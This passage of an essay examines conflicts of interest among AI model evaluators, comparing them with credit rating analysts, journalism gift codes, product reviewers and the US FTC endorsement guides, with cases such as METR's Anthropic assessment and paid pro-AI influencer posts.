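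A rise in a company's rating just before it hires the analyst proves little, because the company may really have become safer. The researchers therefore compared changes in each rating with changes in other agencies' ratings of the same company, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, an analyst's agency raises a company's rating by two notches (steps on the rating scale) in the period before the analyst leaves to work there, while another agency raises it by one. One notch may reflect a real improvement, but the other needs a different explanation. If the analyst's agency had always rated the company a notch higher, that constant gap would cancel out, because the method compares only changes.

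Cornaggia and colleagues found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. Analysts' close knowledge of their future employers doesn't explain it either, because that should have made the ratings more informative, and they became less informative when judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality.

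The prospect of a job can also encourage accuracy. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied analysts who rated securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans), which investment banks put together and sell. Her results suggest that the chance of a job at one of these banks gave analysts a strong incentive to do their work well. Analysts who were optimistic about every bank's deals were no more likely to be hired by a bank, though those who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank.

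Kempf reported similar evidence in an earlier draft. Analysts who went on to work for banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities from their future employers. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, their work on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at the rating agency Moody's.

The two lines of research therefore agree more than their headline findings suggest. Both find the problem in an analyst's judgments of one company, and the evidence on timing points to the period shortly before the move. An analyst's overall accuracy record wouldn't reveal the problem and may even hide it. A study of research analysts, republished by Hedge Fund Alpha, similarly found that bias in forecasts about potential employers was associated with better careers, but bias in forecasts about other companies was not.

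Stock analysts who want a job at a company they cover may have a second reason to rate it favourably. According to a Business Insider article on a paper about analysts' moves to companies they cover, those who give negative ratings also risk losing access to management. An AI reviewer can likewise want both a job at a lab and access to its next preview, so a researcher who found favourable reviews would struggle to tell which motive was responsible.

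The accuracy incentive carries over to AI better when the lab can tell good work from bad. A lab can rerun a benchmark to check the scores, so a benchmark author who wants a job there has good reason to get them right. First impressions are much harder to check, and a reviewer who publishes them may find it easier to be agreeable. The qualities labs value may also vary by job, since a team that has to find faults before a release needs an honest tester, while a marketing department would probably prefer an enthusiast.

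Researchers could apply the same method to AI evaluators who later joined a lab. They would compare each evaluator's scores for that lab's models with other evaluators' scores for the same models, both before and during the hiring talks. They would need the dates of those talks, which evaluators and labs seldom publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR disclosed that one member of a team studying Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a role, had received an offer and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the disclosure. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen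 employees and examined internal data. Their report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR went further here than required by AEF-1, the industry's own standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, evaluators only have to say whether they work for the company while evaluating it, so METR answered "No," as Bak-Coleman points out.

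The review by a colleague was a sensible precaution. A reviewer can check a calculation or ask whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but would find it much harder to notice a question that the conflicted person never asked in an interview. Declining the offer removes the conflict only from that day on, since the person may have wanted the job while doing the work.

Readers had little chance to check the result themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers can largely ignore an evaluator's job prospects when the evidence is public, but here they had to trust the judgment of a small team in which one member had a conflict of interest.

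It isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. A finding that progress had doubled might please investors but embarrass the chief executive. Nothing published suggests that the talks changed METR's estimate in either direction.

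*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's conflict policy. Staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment." A hobbyist can use this test as easily as METR can. But someone who wants to keep working on an assessment may be too optimistic about what an outsider would say, so it is better to ask an actual outsider.

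### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

A lab can also acquire an interest in an evaluator by buying shares in it. In April 2025 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that would work inside OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to the overlap, acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Ownership alone doesn't show which way any pressure would run. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it would gain as a competitor from findings that hurt OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would gain if Goodfire kept OpenAI as a satisfied client. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more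 than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. If it had accepted, Anthropic could have profited from its rival's purchase.

The nature of the work also limits how much the stake could affect the public. OpenAI said Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings, and the conflict matters more for those. The investment was public, so OpenAI could consider it when choosing Goodfire, but someone who reads only the findings may never hear of it.

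Rules on share ownership often bar evaluators from owning shares in labs without barring labs from owning shares in evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it doesn't address a competitor of that company holding equity in the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) comes closer to covering this case. It says that Apollo, another of OpenAI's four assessors, accepts no investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under this rule, an evaluator that expects to assess every large lab would have to refuse investment from all of them.

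Two American heart associations take a less drastic approach to conflicts of interest on the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A benchmark company partly owned by a lab could hardly do the same, because a ranking compares every model with its competitors. It would have to let someone else score the models or disclose the lab's stake beside the ranking.

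### The case for hiring evaluators

Labs can test their models before anyone else, and only they can fix a fault before it reaches customers. Good testers may therefore help a lab's customers more by working at the lab than by working outside it. When lab staff move to outside evaluators, they bring knowledge of how labs work. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, among other things, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. People can learn this by building public benchmarks or by working at a lab, so a strict ban on moving between labs and outside evaluators would exclude many of the people who know most.

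Kempf also urges caution about bans, arguing that restricting analysts' moves to banks without changing how they are paid could lower the quality of ratings, because analysts would lose an incentive to do well. The prospect of a job may matter even more to hobbyists, who earn almost nothing from their benchmarks. Some excellent tests might never be written if writing one disqualified the author from working at a lab.

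When a lab hires an evaluator, the public can lose a tester whose results it could read. Inside the lab, the same person may find more faults but publish none of them. People outside the lab benefit only if it acts on the findings, and they usually can't tell whether it does.

### Disclosure, recusal, cooling-off periods and look-back reviews

Disclosing job talks is the easiest remedy, and a one-person project can adopt it immediately. It is harder to decide when disclosure should start. Few people would disclose a private hope of working at OpenAI, and readers would learn little from it. A reasonable starting point is the first exchange with a lab about a particular role, whichever side began it. The evaluator should state the dates and outcome of the talks, because readers may want to reconsider reviews published during them. If the talks have to stay secret, the evaluator can delay the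 review until they are over.

Recusal means standing aside from a judgment because of a conflict of interest. An organisation can give the work to somebody else. Apollo, for example, excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. A blogger who works alone can skip a release instead. Skipping only the prospective employer's model isn't quite enough, because a harsh review of a competitor's model also helps the employer. The author of an automated benchmark can keep the tasks, settings and scoring rule fixed during talks with the lab, and ask an outsider to run the new models.

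A cooling-off period is a required gap between evaluating a company and working for it, or the reverse. Someone who runs a one-person project can easily observe one after leaving a lab, by waiting a year before ranking that lab's models. Waiting a year before joining a lab is much more expensive, because a hobbyist would give up a year of the lab's salary to protect a blog that may earn nothing. Nobody could enforce the hobbyist's promise to wait, either.

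In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires rating agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to an organisation that the analyst helped to rate. The agency must also carry out a look-back review, in which it examines the new employer's ratings that the analyst worked on in the year before leaving and revises any that a conflict of interest affected. Researchers have used such disclosures to study the problem and found evidence that departing analysts had inflated ratings.

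When a project's only member leaves, nobody remains to do the review. Departing authors can still make it possible by publishing their prompts, the models' answers, the date of each run, and a list of their verdicts on the new employer from the past year. Others can then repeat the most important runs if the old models are still available. If the questions are secret, the author can give them to a successor outside the lab, who should write new ones before testing that lab's next model.

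## What do journalism and product reviewing require?

Companies have long offered journalists and product reviewers gifts, free trips and advance copies. Some newspapers ban these benefits, Consumer Reports avoids them by buying what it tests, and American advertising law mostly requires people to disclose them. Informal AI evaluators can borrow from each approach, but most don't have a large budget or an editor to enforce the rules.

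### Journalism codes

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, has a widely used code of ethics. Under the code, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived," and disclose any they can't avoid. They should also "refuse gifts, favors, fees, free travel and special treatment." Taken literally, this rules out most of what labs offer evaluators, probably including early access, which is a form of special treatment.

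In practice, journalists make exceptions for things they need to write a review. According to the Online News Association's *Gifts, Free Travel and Other Perks*, many accept free tickets to plays, films and sports events, but only to cover the event. Some also accept trinkets such as caps and pens. Many organisations limit these to $20 or $25, and journalists must return anything worth more or give it to charity. Credits that a tester spends entirely on a benchmark are like a review ticket, but leftover credits that pay for the tester's own projects are a gift.

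The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) describes its code as entirely voluntary, with no penalties, and relies on journalists to expose each other's misconduct. Employers' codes are more detailed and do have penalties, and newspapers have fired reporters for accepting gifts. A blogger who adopts the SPJ code has no employer to enforce it.

The New York Times has one of the stricter codes among employers. Its handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, has separate sections on hospitality from sources and on borrowed equipment. Writers and editors for its travel section may not accept free or discounted services "of any sort" from the travel industry, even when they aren't on assignment. iMediaEthics' *Globe & Mail OKs Travel Writers Accepting Free Hotel Rooms, Meals, Airline* quotes this rule and points out that disclosing a free trip doesn't make it acceptable to the Times. Canada's Globe and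 Mail, by contrast, lets its travel writers take free flights, rooms and meals.

The Times also applies its rules to people it doesn't employ. Its memo *To All New York Times Freelancers* (2010) reminded freelance writers that their contracts bound them to the relevant parts of the policy. Hobbs (2019) objected in *Who Can Afford to Be a Times Travel Writer?* that a freelancer may have to pay for an international flight and a hotel, then wait for the newspaper to publish and pay for the article. A strict ban on free travel therefore favours people who already have money, as does a ban on free credits.

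A ban on gifts doesn't cover what a reviewer may promise in return for early access. Journalists routinely accept embargoes, which only delay criticism. They generally refuse to let the subject of an article approve it before publication, because that would let the subject remove criticism. To check a fact such as a price, a reviewer can send the lab a question instead of the draft. Mollick and Willison similarly sign agreements with companies but keep control of their text.

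### Buying, borrowing and keeping products

Product reviewers get what they test in three main ways, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

| How the reviewer gets the product | Who picks the unit | Earliest review | What the reviewer gains | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it anonymously | Reviewer | After sales begin | Nothing from the maker | A paid, ordinary account after release |
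| Borrows and returns it | Maker | Launch day | An early story and temporary use | Free access that ends when the review is finished |
| Keeps it | Maker | Launch day | An early story and the product | Early access plus credits to spend freely |

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit founded in 1936, is the best-known example of anonymous buying. According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, its staff or "secret shoppers" buy products at full retail price from the same places as other customers. Because products such as paint and food can vary by region, it buys them in several parts of the country. It accepts no advertising and no free samples for its ratings. AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports* adds that the organisation sometimes borrows a product for testing, but rates only products it has bought and never keeps a free one.

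Reviewing products this way is expensive. Consumer Reports expected to spend more than $30 million in a year on over 10,000 products and services, or roughly $3,000 each. One run of the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5.1 costs more than four times that average. On a more recent page, *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*, Consumer Reports gives a figure of $33 million and says that its funding comes entirely from members and donors. But it also sells subscriptions to its data, and its intended customers include manufacturers. Even the strictest model of product reviewing can therefore involve some income from the companies under review.

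Outlets that borrow products can publish on launch day without keeping a valuable gift. They still depend on the maker for the next loan, and the maker chooses which unit to send. Creators who keep the product depend on the maker in the same way and also receive a gift. The gift hardly matters when the product is cheap, but a graphics card or a $4,000 computer may be worth more than the income from the review.

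### What anonymous buying prevents

A reviewer who buys a product anonymously prevents the maker from sending an unusually good unit. Suppose the speed of a graphics card varies from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the maker tests 20 cards and sends the fastest to a reviewer, that card will on average be about 3.7 percent faster than a typical one. The reviewer's measurements would be correct, but most customers would get a slower card.

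Buying the product also protects the reviewer from pressure, because the maker can't withdraw something it never provided. It doesn't remove the reviewer's own preferences or guarantee a good test, and a reviewer who buys a single unit may get an unusually bad one.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is an ordinary paid account that the lab doesn't associate with the tester. Testing through such an account after release ensures that the tester gets what other customers get, rather than a preview version or special treatment. Artificial Analysis's mystery-shopper checks partly serve this purpose.

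A toaster stays the same after Consumer Reports buys it, but an AI model usually runs on the lab's or a hosting company's computers. Because the lab can change the model or its settings without telling anyone, a tester has to repeat the test rather than rely on one purchase.

Suppose a tester runs the same 500 tasks two months in a row with the same settings. The model gets the same result on 440, but 40 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so its score falls by 4 points. If nothing had changed, a task would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only a little over 1 percent of the time. The tester has good reason to suspect a change, though the cause could be a temporary fault at the hosting company.

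A tester who checks 20 models every month makes 240 such comparisons a year, so chance alone would produce about three false alarms. It is worth rerunning the tasks a few days later before accusing a lab of making its model worse.

### Nvidia and Hardware Unboxed

In December 2020, Nvidia told the video channel Hardware Unboxed that it would no longer receive Founders Edition graphics cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name. Lal and Franco quote much of the company's email in *The ugly side of Nvidia*. Nvidia complained that the channel's reviews focused on rasterisation, the usual way of drawing a game's three-dimensional scenes on a flat screen, and largely ignored ray tracing, which Nvidia was promoting heavily. Ray tracing simulates the paths of light, which can look more realistic but takes much more computing power.

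Hardware Unboxed could still get press materials, early driver software and cards from other manufacturers that use Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia said it would reconsider its decision to withhold its own cards "should your editorial direction change," which meant the channel would have to change what it tested to get them again.

Nvidia had a reasonable point that buyers might care about ray tracing. Lal and Franco agree that reviews should cover it, but argue that it didn't deserve equal weight because 99 percent of the games on Steam, a large online shop, used only rasterisation. They also point out that Nvidia was quoting the channel's words "Extremely impressive" on its website to promote another of its technologies. Lal and Franco had a stake in the dispute because they write for TechSpot, which publishes the channel's written reviews.

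Hardware Unboxed made the decision public on December 11. Larger channels, including Linus Tech Tips and Gamers Nexus, took its side, and Nvidia apologised and reversed the decision within 48 hours. Pressure on one reviewer can also damage the reputation of others. Gamers Nexus had warned that viewers would now distrust any reviewer who covered ray tracing, even one who had chosen to do so freely.

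Hardware Unboxed had a written explanation it could publish, and its famous friends could share it. Lal and Franco say other outlets have had similar trouble, but that companies often just stop replying. Lal and Franco give no names or numbers, so it isn't clear how common this is.

A lab could put the same kind of pressure on an AI evaluator without asking for a better score. For example, a lab whose model is good at long coding jobs but poor at writing could offer early access only to people who test long coding jobs. Readers would then see mostly tests that suited the lab. A lab could easily promise in writing that access doesn't depend on which tests evaluators choose, and evaluators could quote the promise if the lab broke it.

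### The US Endorsement Guides

American advertising law covers some informal evaluators even if they don't think of themselves as advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive business practices. The Guides are not law, but the FTC can take action against people who ignore them if it believes they have broken the underlying law.

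An endorsement is an advertising, marketing or promotional message that consumers are likely to think reflects the views, findings or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A blogger who buys a product and praises it is not making an endorsement in this sense, because the blogger is only a customer of the maker. If the maker quotes the blogger in an advertisement, the quotation becomes an endorsement.

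A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the seller that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Endorsers need to disclose it if a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about it or expect it. The FTC's examples include payment, free products, family relationships, early access and the chance to appear in media promotions. OpenAI's GPT-5 preview event combined payment, early access and an appearance on camera.

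The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous," which means that ordinary consumers will easily notice and understand it. A video that makes its endorsement in both pictures and speech needs a disclosure in both. The Federal Trade Commission warns in its staff guidance that a notice on a website's home page is not enough, because people may go straight to a single review. A button that links to a disclosure page isn't enough either. Newsletter writers who list all their ties on one page therefore still need to mention any relevant tie in each review.

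A disclosure can be as simple as "Company X gave me this product to try" if the company gave nothing else, but "gifted" alone is too vague. Endorsers don't have to say how much they were paid. Calling early access a "sneak peek" would be misleading if the company also paid for the review.

Paying only for positive reviews, or selling higher places in a website's rankings, is deceptive even if readers know about the payment. The FTC also objects to ranking methods that favour sellers because of their relationship with the website.

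#### Who is liable

The company behind a product can be liable for its endorsers' misleading claims and for their failure to disclose ties to it. According to the FTC, companies should tell endorsers what to disclose, check what they publish and act if they find a problem. Endorsers can be liable too, for example if they praise a product they have never used or hide a payment. Advertising agencies that arrange endorsements can also be liable. In practice, the FTC usually pursues companies and their agencies, but it may act against an individual who ignores warnings.

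It expects more of experts. If an advertisement presents someone as an expert, that person must have tested the product as thoroughly as a real expert normally would. If the advertisement implies a comparison, the expert must have made one. A lab that quotes a well-known developer calling its model the best for coding could break these rules if the developer had hardly tried competing models.

Private lawsuits are another risk. Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit* reports on a proposed class action in New York alleging that the clothing company paid influencers who didn't disclose the deals. The complaint doesn't prove the allegation, but it shows that companies have to worry about customers as well as the FTC.

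### Three invented cases

Several of the FTC's examples about dog food, headphones and woodworking tools fit AI models fairly well. None settles an AI case for certain, because the answer depends on what the audience of a particular post understands.

Suppose a lab gives a developer $2,000 in credits, hoping for publicity, and the developer posts that the lab's new model is excellent. The developer should almost certainly disclose the credits. In the closest FTC example, a manufacturer sends a woodworker an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention, and the woodworker praises it in videos. The woodworker should disclose the gift, even though the manufacturer never asked for praise and even if the woodworker would have praised the lathe anyway. The lab should also have told the developer to disclose the credits.

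The answer is less certain for a very small credit, because the FTC sets no minimum amount. The answer probably changes if the lab gives every new customer the same credit. In another example, a dog-food company sends all buyers of its existing brand a coupon for a free bag without asking for reviews. A customer who then praises the food isn't making an endorsement.

**Unpaid early access.** Suppose a blogger uses a model, unpaid, for two weeks before release and publishes a mostly favourable review on launch day. The FTC lists early access as a possible material connection. If the lab chose the blogger in the hope of a review, and many readers wouldn't realise this, the blogger should disclose the access. If the lab wanted only private reports of faults and the blogger decided independently to publish, the review may not be an endorsement.

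The FTC also considers readers' expectations. It assumes people understand how a newspaper's film critic gets to see a film, but not necessarily how a blogger gets a product. An evaluator would remove most of the doubt with one sentence disclosing the access and saying they were not paid.

The lab has a further duty if it later uses the review in advertising. In one FTC example, a builder endorses a paint and the manufacturer then changes the formula. Before using the endorsement again, the manufacturer has to ask whether the builder still stands by it. Likewise, a lab that has changed its model since the preview should check with the blogger before quoting the old review. The blogger doesn't have to rewrite the original post, as long as readers can easily see its date.

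The hardest case is a small team that tests models from four labs, one of which gave it free credits, and publishes a table of benchmark scores without recommending a model. The definition of an endorsement includes findings as well as opinions, and many readers treat first place as a recommendation. But a table on the team's own website may not be a promotional message on behalf of any lab.

The FTC's example of a headphone review site suggests the benchmark team should be cautious. A site that earns money from some manufacturers should disclose it, even if the money doesn't affect the ranking. However, that site calls its top products the most recommended, which the team doesn't do. The team would have a bigger problem if it used a lab's free credits for extra runs and published only the best result for that lab. The FTC could see this as a method that favours the lab because of its relationship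 with the team, although the FTC's example doesn't cover anything so indirect.

The position is clearer if the lab puts the table in an advertisement. In one example, an internet provider advertises that a testing company found its service the fastest. If the provider paid for the tests, it should say so. In another, a paper manufacturer pays an association to evaluate its product and then displays the association's seal. The manufacturer doesn't have to disclose a reasonable fee, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. It isn't obvious which example fits AI benchmarks better. Most readers probably don't expect a lab to have paid for a benchmark it quotes, but that could change as the practice becomes better known.

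### Rules in the United Kingdom

British rules are broadly similar. According to *Influencer Law Explained*, a guide from the influencer-marketing company IQFluence, a post needs an advertising label if a brand has paid for it or controls it. Labels such as "#gifted" are often insufficient. The Advertising Standards Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority share responsibility for the rules.

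By that summary, a developer who receives free credits would need to consider a label, since credits are a form of payment. Early access with only an embargo is less clear, because control over timing is much weaker than control over content. If the lab insisted on approving the text, the review would look much more like an advertisement. The FTC says its rules can also apply to endorsers abroad, such as a London video maker, if it is foreseeable that American consumers would see and act on the endorsement.

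### The Build American AI posts

An advertising label can be accurate and still omit who paid, which is what readers most need to know. In spring 2026, two family influencers posted in favour of American AI on Instagram. One explained how AI helped her stay organised, then said it was important to keep building it in the United States. The other told her 412,000 followers that investment in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who had paid.

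The sponsor was Build American AI, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The group campaigns against the big technology companies and its press release is hostile, but the details come from WIRED. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fundraising network. Fortune (2025) reported that the network began with more than $100 million and had the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A marketing agency offered some creators $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about competition from China.

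A follower who saw the label on the first post would have known that the opinion was paid for, but not that the money came from a group trying to influence AI policy. They might reasonably have guessed that the sponsor sold a calendar app. The FTC's staff advise naming the sponsor if its identity is unclear and would matter to consumers. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the advertising industry's self-regulator found a similar problem with posts for Cariuma shoes on magazines' social media accounts, where the word "Sponsored" didn't make clear whether the magazines or the shoe company had sponsored the posts.

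The same problem can easily arise in a review of AI models. If a video compares four labs' models and is labeled only "ad," viewers can't tell which lab's score to treat with suspicion. The label "Google paid for this video" would tell them, and it takes hardly more room.

It is uncertain whether any federal rule required the two influencers to name Build American AI. The FTC defines a product broadly enough to include a whole industry, so a paid post praising American AI could in principle be an endorsement. But the FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, and these posts were somewhere between a product endorsement and a political advertisement. The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign spending, has also left a gap. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that influencers could continue to take money for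 political posts without a federal duty to disclose it. Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*, argued that the gap was still open in July 2026. Most social media platforms have disclosure rules but enforce them unevenly.

Some paid posts may have no label. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The evidence is indirect. The posts used tracking links associated with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks, and the firm declined to comment. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

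## What does credit rating teach about evaluators paid by the evaluated?

Advertising rules mostly require people to disclose who paid them, but credit ratings can be skewed even when everyone knows who pays for them. For about fifty years, bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Economists have found that ratings tend to be more generous when the fee is larger or when the issuer can easily switch agencies.

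### How sellers came to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and how much lenders would recover if it didn't. Grades run from AAA, the best, to D, which means the borrower has defaulted, and BBB or better counts as investment grade. As Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, ratings let investors compare tens of thousands of bonds on one scale. Regulators rely on them too. Some pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must set aside depends on the ratings of what they own. Companies want high ratings because they then pay less interest, while most investors want accurate ones.

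Rating agencies originally charged investors. They began charging bond issuers instead, and letting investors read ratings for free, in the early 1970s, when photocopying became cheap and subscribers could easily share what they had bought. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425 percent of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million issue could cost $212,500.

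Charging readers doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2025) point out that an influential subscriber may own bonds that would gain from an upgrade, or may want new bonds to get low ratings so that they pay more interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want more income without setting aside more capital.

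### The switch at S&P

The clearest evidence on the issuer-pays model comes from the early 1970s, when the two largest agencies charged different parties. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

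The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. A stronger economy can't explain the rise, because it was measured against Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the fees caused the rise rather than a general change of standards at S&P. But the comparison doesn't show which agency was more accurate before 1974, so part of the rise may have corrected ratings that were too strict.

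Long relationships between agencies and issuers seem to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies with longer relationships with their rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often.

### Shopping and catering

Ratings shopping means collecting opinions from several agencies and publishing the most favourable. Suppose a bank packages $1 billion of loans into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which divides the income from the loans among several layers of investors. Losses fall on the lowest layer first, so the top layer can earn an AAA rating even if some of the loans are poor. The bank wants this layer to be as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on it. Agency A's model supports an AAA layer of $700 million, Agency B's $750 million and Agency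 C's $800 million. The bank hires Agency C, so investors see only the most generous opinion, even though all three agencies are honest.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that before the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, a bank could hide an unwanted rating by paying a small fee to end the rating agency's contract. A lab that publishes only its best private score on Chatbot Arena makes a similar selection, but among its own models rather than among rating agencies.

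An agency that keeps losing business may loosen its standards, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. In the example, Agency A would approve an AAA layer of $800 million to win a fee. Investors would then see two agencies agree and feel safer, although the second opinion added no information.

Among the 2,790 CDOs that Griffin and colleagues examined, AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one. If ratings shopping were the only problem, the layers with both ratings should have done better, because they had satisfied two honest judges. In the 716 deals for which the researchers had both agencies' assumptions, those assumptions often differed widely even when the ratings were identical. When Moody's assumptions supported an AAA layer 10 percent larger than S&P's did, S&P exceeded its own model by about 7 percent. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded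 its model by 3.5 percent. One former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one questionable deal. The banker got the AAA ratings he wanted from another agency.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) measured how far one large rating agency departed from its model before the 2008 crisis, using 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA layers were on average 12.1 percent larger than the model implied, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. The agency made the largest upward adjustments to deals that did badly in the model. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA layers, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the deal, and the agency raised this to 69.4 percent. Insurance and experienced managers did not explain the adjustments. Griffin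 and Tang estimate that the AAA layers would on average have received a BBB rating if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

Deals with larger adjustments later had more downgrades, a pattern Griffin and Tang also reported in the 2012 published version. If the analysts had been adding good information that the model lacked, those deals should have done better. Neither study can show what the analysts were thinking, and some may have been sincerely optimistic during a boom. But optimism alone doesn't easily explain why each agency moved toward its more lenient competitor.

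### When reputation protects readers

Agencies have long replied that selling good ratings would ruin them. Investors value a rating only while they trust the agency, so an agency's future fees depend on its accuracy today. S&P once claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues." Becker and Milbourn cite a study of S&P and Moody's from 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays produces better ratings than the alternatives. The institute points out that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs of the 2008 crisis, lower-rated securities defaulted more often.

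This is a fair point in the agencies' favour, but ratings can be in the right order and still be too high. If every AAA bond deserved an A and every A bond deserved a BBB, the order would be correct, but an investor who trusted the AAA rating would take on more risk than the rating implied.

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to S&P and Moody's when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more of the market, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose and became less informative about bond yields, although many policymakers had expected competition to improve ratings.

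S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's market share grew. In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn argue that building a reputation costs money now and pays off through future profits, which competition reduces. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn anticipated this objection, reporting that Fitch's growth did not follow booms in borrowing or profits, and that accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. These checks help, but they don't settle whether competition caused the decline. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) returned to the problem in *Does Increased Competition Affect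 Credit Ratings?*

Reputation is also a weak check on evaluators when mistakes take years to appear. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before the borrower has to repay it. Stock analysts make shorter forecasts and are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition among these analysts had good effects. Competition may therefore help when evaluators compete for readers, but do harm when they compete for the favour of the companies they judge.

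### The American rules

Ten credit rating agencies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2024. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of their ratings, so its rules deal with conflicts of interest and disclosure. Anyone who helps to determine a rating, or the method behind it, may not take part in sales or marketing or be influenced by them. Agencies must publish standard statistics on how well their ratings have performed, their rating histories, and a description of their methods. SEC staff stress that users still have to judge for themselves whether an agency is any good.

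Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) bans some conflicts outright. An agency may not issue a rating for a client that provided 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year. The agency and the analysts who work on a rating may not directly own securities of the company they are rating. The analysts also may not accept gifts from that company, except for items worth no more than $25 in total that are provided in normal business, such as at meetings.

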